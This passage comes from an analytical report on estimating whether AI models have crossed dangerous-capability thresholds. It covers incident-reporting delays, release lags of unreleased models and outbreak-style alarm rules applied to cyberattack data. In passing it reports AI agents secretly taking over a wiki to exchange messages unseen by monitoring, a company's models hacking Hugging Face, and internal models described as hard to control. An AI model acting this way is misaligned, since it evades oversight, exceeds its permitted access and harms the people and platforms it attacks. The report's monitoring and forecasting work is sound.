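Sudden changes caused other errors, several of which could have equivalents in AI.

| What happened | Effect on the nowcasts | Possible equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony reported more slowly | Too low | A wave of attacks leaves investigators with a backlog |
| Bremen removed incorrect records | Too high | Investigators find that AI was not involved in some incidents |
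| Fewer reports arrived over Easter | Too low | Database editors add little over a holiday |
| The milder Omicron variant spread | Too high in the method using infections | Better defences stop more attacks from causing harm |

Wolffram and colleagues also had trouble choosing the final counts to judge nowcasts against. They used the figures of August 8, 2022 for every nowcast, but hospitals had 259 days to add late reports for the first date in the study and only 100 for the last. In retrospect, they thought a fixed reporting period for every date might have been better. An analyst of AI incidents could likewise estimate how many of each month's incidents reach a particular database within a year, which gives every month the same amount of time.

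### What AI incident databases contain

The AI Incident Database is a widely used public record to which anyone can submit an incident. Its scope is broad, and the examples in its own description range from a driverless car that kills a pedestrian to a trading algorithm that crashes a market. Most entries therefore have little to do with dangerous capability thresholds, so an analyst would have to select the relevant ones before building a triangle.

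Its editors work mainly from news coverage and combine reports about the same event into one entry. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed 962 incidents with 4,743 related reports, about five per incident. The triangle should count each incident once, using its earliest report, so that a heavily covered incident doesn't look like several.

These data show right truncation. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the database keeps adding incidents to past years. The counts also depend on media coverage. The database's editor told TIME that growing media attention explains part of the rise in reported incidents, and that journalists cover only some of the incidents that happen.

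Other trackers provide less independent evidence than you would expect from their number. The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, so it misses any incident the database misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a separate AI Incidents Monitor and has published a common reporting framework. The European Commission (2025) tries to align its reporting rules with that framework, which could eventually make records easier to combine.

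Editors of incident databases also have to judge what happened in each incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about their causes and severity is unavoidable. If editors later reclassify an incident, the analyst should keep both the old and new classifications, as with a revised test score.

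### Legal duties to report

News coverage has no deadline, but some developers must now report serious incidents to governments. The table shows the position on December 5, 2026.

| Place | Status | Deadline for developers of advanced models | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | In force | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | When the developer becomes aware |
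| California | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York | Starts January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred |

In the EU, the duty covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and reports go to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies that sign the code of practice accept more precise deadlines. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment (ALLAI, 2025). They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

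A separate EU reporting duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as some AI used in regulated products. But according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU has postponed the main rules for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Regular reports about them are therefore unlikely before then.

California's *SB 53* requires developers to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, except for the 24-hour warnings, which go to an appropriate authority, such as the police. Each report must include the date of the incident (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), so the office could build a reporting triangle. Outsiders can't, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymised, combined information once a year (McGuireWoods, 2025).

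New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. Incident reports under the act will have to give the incident's date and state whether it involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI. That could provide evidence about unreleased models if New York makes the information available. Illinois has also passed a law on advanced AI that involves incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

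Reports may arrive faster once New York's law takes effect, as in the invented example. An analyst can allow for a change in delays from January 1, 2027, as Höhle and an der Heiden did for May 23, 2011. California's rules could also change. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen its law after the company's own models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The existing law had not covered that attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

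### How long AI reports take

An analyst can't use the legal deadlines to estimate the delay between an incident and its report, because the clock starts when a company learns of the incident, which may be months after it happened. Companies may also report early or late. *Timeliness of Surveillance during Outbreak of Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infection* (Altmann, Wadl and colleagues, 2011) found that reports arrived faster than the law required during the 2011 outbreak in Germany.

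No published study appears to have measured how reporting delays vary across AI incidents, and individual cases give only a rough idea. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages for two months, producing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If "spring" means March to May, public confirmation came about three to six months after the activity.

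The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the incident but would not say when, which leaves the reporting delay unknown. OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the company discussed it publicly, so the Commission may have received the report well before the public heard of the incident, or only afterwards.

One case can't show what share of reports arrives within a month. To measure that, an analyst could save a copy of the AI Incident Database every week and record when each incident first appears. This would take at least as long as the longest delay the analyst wants to estimate. Until then, any correction for AI incidents rests on assumed delays, so the analyst should show the results under several plausible sets of delays.

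### Which gaps a correction can fill

The reporting triangle works well when delays are fairly steady and the analyst has a full record of when past reports arrived. A news-based count of minor incidents, such as chatbot failures, might eventually meet both conditions. The analyst can also adjust for a known change in delays once enough reports have arrived to show its size.

The triangle can't recover incidents that nobody ever reports, because they never appear in the past record. If only half of all incidents ever reach a database, the corrected counts of 40, 50 and 50 correspond to 80, 100 and 100 real incidents, so the trend is right but the level is too low. But if the real number stays at 100 while the share that people eventually report rises from 40% to 50%, the corrected count rises from 40 to 50. Greater media attention or a new law could raise that share, so an analyst can't assume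 that a rise in the corrected count means more incidents.

The wiki case shows several ways an incident can go unreported. Existing monitoring didn't catch the agents' activity, and a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. The Next Web also points out that the EU code has no obvious deadline for reporting unintended behaviour that causes no measurable harm. Such behaviour may still be important evidence of what a model can do. The EU duty also applies only once a model is on the market, but OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack mainly to an internal research model it had never released.

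Comparing two independent lists can sometimes help estimate how many incidents are missing from both. If journalists recorded 40 incidents, a regulator recorded 30, and 20 appeared on both lists, the journalists caught two thirds of the regulator's incidents. If they caught two thirds of all incidents, the total would be 60, with 10 missing from both lists. But analysts need to identify which incidents appear on both lists, and California's confidentiality rules prevent this. The estimate will also be too low if the same prominent incidents tend to reach both lists.

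Delaying reports of incidents because they are serious causes a different error. A company might withhold details of an attack until it has fixed the weakness, or because it fears a lawsuit. Suppose five of November's 50 incidents were serious and none has become public. The estimated total of 50 could still be right, but dividing zero serious reports by 40% gives zero serious incidents. A separate triangle for serious incidents would help if they were common, but there may be too few past cases to estimate their delays. Governments may be in a better position than the public, because the shortest legal deadlines apply to some of the most serious incidents.

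The same problem affects test results. Suppose testers have published 12 evaluations of recent models, and past delays suggest that these are 60% of the total completed. About eight are then unpublished. If 10% of earlier evaluations found a particular dangerous ability, and the unpublished ones are similar and independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight found it. If testers hold back alarming results for longer, the share among the unpublished evaluations might be 30%, which would raise the chance to 94%. Both chances would be lower if several of the evaluations covered the same model, because their results would tend to agree.

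## Estimating the capability of unreleased models

Corrections for reporting delay estimate incidents and test results that outsiders have not yet seen. Outsiders also have not seen the newest models, and an analyst can correct for this in a similar way, using the time companies take to release what they build.

### Adding the release lag

Suppose every company releases each model four months after it first works. The best model in existence today will then be the best public model in four months. If the public frontier keeps rising at its recent pace,

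internal frontier = public frontier + rate of progress × release lag.

In the earlier invented example, the threshold was 160. After a quick test, the analyst estimated the public frontier at 158.7 and put the chance of a crossing at 22%. Capability was growing by 1.25 points a month, and the variance by 0.25. Suppose the analyst sees a 25% chance that the release lag is two months, a 50% chance that it is four and a 25% chance that it is six.

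| Release lag | Probability of this lag | Estimated frontier | Standard deviation | Chance of being above 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (public models only) | – | 158.7 | 1.7 | 22% |
| Two months | 25% | 161.2 | 1.9 | 73% |
| Four months | 50% | 163.7 | 2.0 | 97% |
| Six months | 25% | 166.2 | 2.1 | Over 99% |

Weighting the last three chances by the probability of each lag gives about a 92% chance that some existing model is above the threshold. The rise from 22% comes entirely from the assumed lags.

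The quality of the tests matters much less. With the same lags, the chance would have been about 80% without the quick test, and 99% if testers had measured the public frontier at 158.7 with no error.

The formula assumes a model is as capable when it first works as when it is released. Developers usually keep training a model in between, so the formula can overestimate the internal frontier. It can also underestimate the frontier, because progress inside a company may be faster than the public trend. Outsiders have already revised their estimates of Anthropic's pace based on internal data.

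### Release lags in 2025 and 2026

Companies rarely announce when a model first worked, so an analyst has to start from the earliest dated sign that it existed. For several models, that is the day outside testers received a version. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to help collect these dates from system cards, then spot-checked them. The table adds Epoch AI's dates for o3 and the date of Claude Mythos Preview's first internal use. It also includes the evening OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

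| Model | Earliest dated sign | Release | Minimum lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | December 20, 2024: publication | April 16, 2025 | 117 days |
| GPT-5 | July 10, 2025: METR receives a version | August 7, 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 22, 2025: AISI receives a version | September 29, 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 13, 2025: AISI begins testing | November 24, 2025 | 11 days |
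| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 24, 2026: Apollo Research receives a version | February 5, 2026 | 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026: internal use begins | Withheld; a newer model, Claude Fable 5, launched June 9, 2026 | 105 days, to the newer model |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2, 2026: SecureBio begins testing | April 23, 2026 | 21 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 6, 2026: OpenAI's cyber assessment | September 3, 2026 | 28 days |

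Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, so its row counts the days until the public could use a newer model of the same class. The minimum lags range from one week to almost 17 weeks, with a median of about three and a half weeks. Weighting these eight lags equally in the invented example would put the chance of a crossing at about 51%, compared with 92% under the analyst's assumed lags.

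The true lags are longer than these minimums, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training after the Hugging Face attack in July, so an early version probably existed weeks before the August assessment. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck and Anders put the time from the end of GPT-4's initial training to its release at about seven months, and estimate that OpenAI kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months.

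It can also be unclear when a lag ends. Astra went to a limited set of organisations on September 3 and to most paying users over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Fable 5 is a harder case because, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it hands certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while the same underlying model without the safeguards scores far higher on tests such as exploit development. On June 9, ordinary customers got a Mythos-class model for most work but not for hacking, so an outsider who tested Fable 5's cyber skills would mostly have measured Opus 4.8.

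OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). This can delay first internal use, so a lag counted from that date leaves out the time the evaluation takes.

A release does not close the gap between a developer's public and internal models. OpenAI reported in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it began training a model "significantly more capable" than Astra on August 28, six days before Astra's launch. The same day, OpenAI also restarted a large training run it had paused, and it had been holding back some runs for future versions of Astra. If the new model became GPT-6.2, whose system card appeared on November 17, more than eleven weeks passed between the start of training and the system card. This link is only a guess based on the dates.

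### Why past lags mislead

Seven of the eight models in the table were released to the public, and Claude Mythos Preview is included only because Anthropic disclosed it and later launched a successor. The table is therefore right-truncated, like a list of recent incidents. It doesn't yet include any model that a company has held for nine months without announcing, and it may never include models that are never released.

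One such model took part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first called it a "pre-release model", then said in an update that it was an internal research prototype "never intended for public release", as Gizmodo reported. An analyst relying on the first description would have wrongly expected OpenAI to release it.

A more serious problem is that the lag depends on the capability the analyst is trying to estimate. Anthropic's three ordinary releases in the table have minimum lags of 7 to 12 days. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because of its cyber abilities, and the wait for a public successor was 105 days. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2, in 2019, that its developer initially withheld from the public entirely. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened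 protections against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. An average over all past models therefore likely underestimates the lag for the models that matter most.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that some company crossed a threshold three months ago, but no public model is above it. If companies released every model within two months, the absence of such a model would rule out the crossing. If they held dangerous models back for six months, the model would not be public yet, and the chance would stay at 50%. If the analyst considered the two policies equally likely, the chance would fall to 33%. Until the analyst knows how long companies hold back dangerous models, the absence of a public model above the threshold is weak evidence that no company has crossed it.

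But a longer lag doesn't always mean a larger gap in capability. In August 2026, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for the models it planned to release, while its largest planned run remained on hold. Multiplying the whole lag by the usual rate of progress would count improvement that may not have happened during the pause.

Competition also affects how long companies wait to release a model. Buck and Anders think that pressure from rivals has pushed companies to release models soon after testing them, but that a company far ahead, perhaps because AI was speeding up its research, could wait longer. The leading company's delay matters most, and it may differ from the others'.

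### What employees told Axios

By late November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' best models might never be safe to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates spoke to the news site Axios. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some people at the companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only, and others have questioned whether to train new ones at all.

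OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that a large gap exists or says how large it is.

The report appeared on November 24, a week after the GPT-6.2 system card. If the employees were comparing their best models with the newest public ones, the gap was large even soon after a major release.

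The report contains no benchmark scores, no dates for when the models first worked and no release lags. "Far more powerful" could mean five points on a capability index or 20. The sources may also have been describing the same few models, so their two dozen accounts may not be independent. Worried employees may also be more willing than others to talk to a reporter.

An analyst can still use the report to adjust the probabilities. Suppose the analyst considered a small gap and a large gap equally likely, and expected employees to give such an account 90% of the time if the gap was large and 45% of the time if it was small. The report would then raise the probability of a large gap from 50% to 67%. That justifies giving more weight to long lags, but it doesn't show which dangerous ability, if any, the models have.

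### What proofs reveal

Mathematical results are firmer evidence, because a computer can check a proof even if outsiders know nothing about the model that found it. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI set its new internal model to work on a few problems in addition to all the open Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. By September 5, a group of about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI published the result three days later. Outsiders thus learned about something a model could do when it had been in training for less than two weeks.

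The proof gives a lower bound on what the model could do in mathematics with a very large compute budget. The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on this problem alone, and a group with much less computing power might have failed.

The problems that remained unsolved do not provide an upper bound either, because OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. It did so after the agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, which made Navier–Stokes look promising. Astra had also solved ten open problems before its release, none of which had seen progress for at least a decade, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*. Such announcements show what a model can do at its best, but not how often it succeeds.

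Two attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, provide a rare comparison over time. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on August 10, describes how an unreleased research version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but made progress on a related problem. On November 15, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, finished a proof with an unreleased version of Claude. The 14-week gap suggests very fast progress, although some of the difference could reflect better elicitation or more effort instead of a stronger model, because Alpöge worked with Claude on the proof.

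The same case shows that a company's other business can delay even good news. Golden (2026) reported in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* that Alpöge asked Anthropic's chief executive about announcing the proof when the company was about to list its shares, and made it public on November 20, the day after the listing. The delay was only five days, but a company could take much longer to disclose a finding about a dangerous ability.

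These proofs show that a model was ahead of every public model in one field, but not by how many points on a capability index. Analysts can't measure the gap by waiting for a public model to prove the same theorem, because later models may have seen the published proof in training. After such a proof, an analyst could reasonably raise their estimate of the model's general capability while remaining very uncertain whether it has crossed any biological threshold.

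### Comparing the sources of evidence

A company sometimes discloses that an unreleased model has a dangerous ability. OpenAI at first could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had Critical cyber ability, but by September 1, after more tests, it believed that the model did. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. If OpenAI was right, the threshold was crossed no later than September 1. When a company publishes this much, an analyst should use the result directly instead of estimating the model's ability from a typical lag.

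Outside testing provides a check on the company, but it is often brief. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. The EU's code of practice lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. Testers also tend to receive a model shortly before its release, so they may never see one that a company doesn't plan to release.

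A company's computing capacity gives a rough idea of how much computation it could use to train a model. *My picture of the present in AI* includes a guess that Anthropic used around 10²⁷ operations to train Mythos, based on the company's overall computing supply. However, training computation is a poor guide to a model's ability. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, xAI trained Grok 4 with more than seven times as much computation as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later. Grok 4 still scores lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with 147.4 to GPT-5's 150.0.

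Forecasters can also ask people with inside knowledge how far ahead they are. Buck and Anders estimate that joining a frontier company would be about as informative for a well-connected safety researcher as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Using that figure as the release lag in the invented example would give an 83% chance that the threshold has already been crossed. But the estimate covers everything useful for safety, including training methods and company attitudes, and Buck and Anders expected little of the advantage to come from learning about capabilities early. Employees also know mainly about their own company.

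*My picture of the present in AI* offers guesses that are closer to what a nowcast needs. For the start of April 2026, it puts the 80% time horizon at a bit over an hour for the best public models and a bit under two hours for the best internal ones. The gap is less than one doubling, or at most roughly four months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
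|---|---|---|
| Company disclosure | A dated finding about the dangerous ability | The company decides what to publish and when |
| Outside access | An independent check before release | Testers may have only days, and may not see every model |
| Published results | A firm lower bound in one field | Companies publish successes, and the skill may not transfer |
| Computing capacity | The rough size of a possible training run | Size predicts ability poorly |
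| Staff statements | That a gap exists, and perhaps its rough size | Outsiders can't check them |

California's SB 53 requires companies to send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports every three months on risks from models they use internally, according to Buck and Anders. State analysts may therefore be able to estimate the capability of unreleased models better than the public can.

### Turning points into months

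The basic formula converts months into points, but an analyst may also need to convert points into months, for example if a company discloses that its best internal model is eight points ahead. The measured gap between open-weight and closed models shows how unreliable such conversions can be, even when every model is available for testing.

Epoch AI found that open models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap in index scores was eight points, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, and at the index's recent pace of about 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take about seven months. An eight-point gap can therefore represent four, seven or eight and a half months, depending on the method used to convert points to time.

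The figures differ partly because the frontier rises in jumps. When the open model Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026, it was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which was 7.8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, widening the gap by more than a quarter.

The measured gap also depends on the tests. In spring 2026, open models were about four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers of open models may have trained on the public questions or tuned their models to them, which would make the models look stronger than they are. The gap on private benchmarks may be overstated, because some testers run open models through outside hosting services that can slightly reduce their performance.

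In the invented example, a four-month lag added five points to the estimate. If gaining eight points takes eight and a half months, the same lag adds only 3.8 points, and the chance of a crossing with that lag falls from 97% to 89%. If gaining eight points takes four months, the chance exceeds 99%. These differences are small because the assumed lag already puts the estimate well above the threshold. They would be much larger if the threshold were at 164.

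### Bounds when the lags are unknown

An analyst may conclude that the released models are too unlike the unreleased ones to justify any set of probabilities for the lag. Even then, the chance of a crossing in the example is at least the public figure of 22%, because the internal frontier is never below the public one.

Further assumptions narrow the range. In the example, a longer lag always means a higher chance, so the average chance over any set of lags lies between the chances at the shortest and longest lags in that set.

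| What the analyst is willing to assume | Lowest chance | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the lag | 22% | 100% |
| One week to one month | 28% | 48% |
| Up to six months, with at least half the probability on two months or more | 48% | Over 99% |
| Two to six months | 73% | Over 99% |
| Two to six months, with growth as low as 0.75 points a month | 54% | Over 99% |

Without a limit on the lag, the upper bound is 100% for any threshold, because a company might be holding a model it will never release. A tighter bound would require another kind of evidence, such as a limit on available computing power.

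An analyst can also calculate how long the lag must be to change the answer. The chance of a crossing passes 50% at a lag of about one month, and 90% at about three. The simpler question is then whether any company has a model at least a month ahead of the public ones. OpenAI's o3 and a model of Claude Mythos Preview's class each took more than three months to reach the public, so such a lead is plausible, but two cases out of eight don't show how common it is.

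Learning when the leading company's best unreleased model first worked could narrow the range more than another public test. If outsiders knew that every company's best unreleased model had first worked within the past month, the highest chance in the example would fall from 100% to 48%.

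## Looking for signs of a crossing in incidents and attacks

Outsiders who can't test an unreleased model may still see signs of what existing models can do, for example in cyberattacks. One way to look for these signs is syndromic surveillance, a method from public health. Emergency room staff record a patient's fever and cough at once, but a laboratory may need days to identify the infection. A health agency that counts such complaints every day can therefore notice an unusual rise before it knows the cause.

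*Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) reports that England's public health agency has used this method routinely since 2001. By the time of the study, the agency was analysing more than 12,000 series a day from emergency rooms, family doctors and a telephone health line. Early warning of biological terrorism was one of the first reasons for checking such data daily.

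The AI equivalent of a patient's complaint is an event that would be hard to explain unless some model had the dangerous ability. An analyst would count these events each week, correct the counts for reporting delays, and use a rule to decide when a rise is large enough to investigate.

### Rules for raising an alarm

The simplest rule compares the latest count with a control limit, a level that ordinary variation rarely exceeds. A version from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), called EARS C1, takes the previous seven days as its baseline. If their mean is *ȳ* and their standard deviation is *s*, a common form of the rule raises an alarm when today's count *y*ₜ satisfies

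*y*ₜ > *ȳ* + 3*s*.

In an invented example, an emergency room saw 14, 23, 20, 19, 25, 22 and 17 patients with a fever and a cough over the past seven days. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 3.7, so the limit is about 31. A count of 32 or more today would raise an alarm.

This rule suits new data series because it needs only a week of history, but a large outbreak raises its baseline. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014) applied the rule to weekly German *Salmonella* reports. An outbreak in 2011 pushed the limit so high that the rule would have missed a smaller outbreak right after it.

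The Farrington method, which Salmon and colleagues call the method of choice at European public health institutes, uses several years of data instead. It first fits a trend to past counts,

log *μ*ₜ = *α* + *βt*,

where *μ*ₜ is the expected count in week *t*. It assumes that the variance of the counts is *φμ*ₜ, and a *φ* above 1 allows them to vary more than independent random events would. To allow for seasons, the original version uses only weeks from the same time of year. With five years of data and three weeks on either side of the date, that gives 35 reference weeks. The method gives less weight to weeks that look like past outbreaks, then raises an alarm if the new count is above the upper limit of its prediction.

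Allowing for a trend matters for AI because more people use it every month, so most counts of AI-related events would rise even if models stopped improving. But nobody has five years of comparable data on AI-assisted attacks. Allowing for a trend can also hide a real signal, because if improving models cause a steady rise in attacks, that rise becomes part of the expected trend and triggers no alarm.

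Both rules judge one count at a time, so they can miss a small increase that lasts. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up the excesses:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *y*ₜ − *μ* − *k*).

Here *μ* is the expected count and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation, often half the increase the analyst wants to detect. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't offset a later rise. The rule raises an alarm when *S*ₜ passes a limit *h*.

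Suppose the emergency room expects 20 patients a day and wants to detect an increase of four. It sets *k* at 2 and *h* at 20.

| Day | Patients | Patients minus 22 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 26 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 25 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 27 | 5 | 14 |
| 6 | 29 | 7 | 21 |

CUSUM raises an alarm on day 6, although no single day exceeded the earlier control limit of 31. A lower *h* would have raised the alarm sooner but would cause more false alarms.

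### Choosing what to count

The best signs are events that would be rare without the dangerous ability. The total number of AI incidents is a poor sign because it rises with press coverage and the number of users. The table lists some better candidates, but each could have other causes.

| Area | Possible sign | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Attackers with little known skill use previously unknown flaws | They bought the method, or investigators misjudged their skill |
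| Cyber | Software makers fix many more vulnerabilities | They are searching harder, or counting more bugs as vulnerabilities |
| Biology | DNA suppliers flag more suspicious orders | Stricter screening, more customers or more false matches |
| Biology | AI companies block more requests about dangerous agents | More users, curious testers or a stricter filter |
| AI research | Better models appear faster without more computing power | Good human ideas, or the release of older models that companies had held back |
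| AI research | Agents finish more of a company's research tasks | Staff give the agents easier tasks |

The number of known software vulnerabilities rose sharply in autumn 2026. Martin (2026) reported on November 3 in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that major technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them.

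Defenders found many of these flaws, but that matters little for a capability threshold, because a model that can find a flaw for a defender can also find it for an attacker. The number of flaws found could also have risen because defenders ran the same models more often. Finding flaws that had survived years of expert searching would be stronger evidence of a new ability than finding many ordinary ones.

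Signs of a crossing in biology have to come from the early steps of an attack, because hospital data would reveal the attack only after people fell ill. Signs of automated AI research appear mostly inside AI companies, so outsiders depend on what those companies publish.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Japan provides the clearest numbers. Companies there must report certain leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission, whose *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) gives monthly counts of leaks through unauthorised access.

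| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports of leaks affecting over a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate of reports in October was about nine times the rate from April to June. A trend line fitted to the logarithms of the April to September counts predicts about 162 reports for the first 16 days of October. Companies filed five times as many, which would have triggered an alarm under any reasonable rule.

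CUSUM could have raised an alarm earlier. With an expected count of 171 a month (the April to June average), an allowance of 10 and a limit of 80, the running sum is 31 after July and 85 after August, so August's figures would have set off the alarm. But the timing depends on the baseline. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 1,256 reports for the previous fiscal year, or about 105 a month. An analyst who used that figure would have had an alarm in May. Counting by month also delays detection, and *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model*, a review of these methods, advises against monthly counts when early detection is a goal.

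An alarm doesn't show why reports rose. More reporting could explain part of the rise. The Personal Information Protection Commission counts each leak in the month when it receives the first report, so some of October's reports may concern earlier attacks. A company and its contractor may also both report the same event. An attack on one marketing service on November 13 caused leaks affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). That attack came too late to affect the October count, but it shows how one successful attack could produce thousands of reports.

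More reporting probably can't explain the whole surge, though. In 16 days, the regulator received 22 reports of leaks affecting more than a million people, compared with 19 in the previous six months. If companies had only become more willing to report minor leaks, the rate of very large ones should have stayed about the same. Some of the 22 may be duplicates, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

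AI seems to have played a part. *Double Trouble* (2026), Nippon.com's summary of the Japanese data, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but the regulator's table doesn't separate those attacks from others. The NCSC had more direct evidence from incidents in the UK. On November 24, it reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses exploited were new, and the NCSC found that the tools gave attackers "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get.

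The NCSC instead pointed to greater speed, scale and persistence at a lower cost. Attackers were using software made for testing defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Cheaper access and wider use therefore explain the British record better than a new ability does. The same is probably true of Japan, where the timing was similar but there is less evidence.

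AI may still have crossed a cyber threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold includes removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, which AI could do without any new technique. The surge could be a late sign of an earlier crossing. If open models powered many of October's attacks, the best closed models probably had the same ability earlier. Epoch AI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four months on average, which would put the crossing around June, or earlier if attackers needed time to adopt the open models.

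Ordinary attacks also don't show what the best models can do. On December 1, a week after its report on attacks, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking exercise, a result the NCSC called "a significant step up in cyber capability". This is consistent with the NCSC's earlier report, because criminals were mostly using cheap tools on familiar weaknesses while AISI was testing models near the frontier.

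### How often an alarm would be right

Crossings are rare, so even a good rule would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 1% chance each week that a crossing occurs and begins to affect the counts. The rule raises an alarm in 80% of such weeks and in 5% of all other weeks. Then

P(crossing | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14%.

In 10,000 weeks, there would be 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones. An alarm would raise the estimated probability of a crossing that week from 1% to 14%, which may justify an urgent evaluation but would be a poor reason to announce that a crossing had happened.

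If the rule gave false alarms in only 1% of weeks and still caught 80% of crossings, about 45% of its alarms would be right. In practice, a stricter rule usually misses more crossings. Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, tested 21 methods on 231,000 simulated series, with outbreaks in 6.2% of the weeks tested. The table compares two of the methods with a group of four.

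| Method | Outbreaks detected | Alarms in weeks with an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal regression with a strict limit | 45% | 68% |
| Improved Farrington | 43% | 58% |
| Four versions of CUSUM, with default settings | 77–84% | About 10% |

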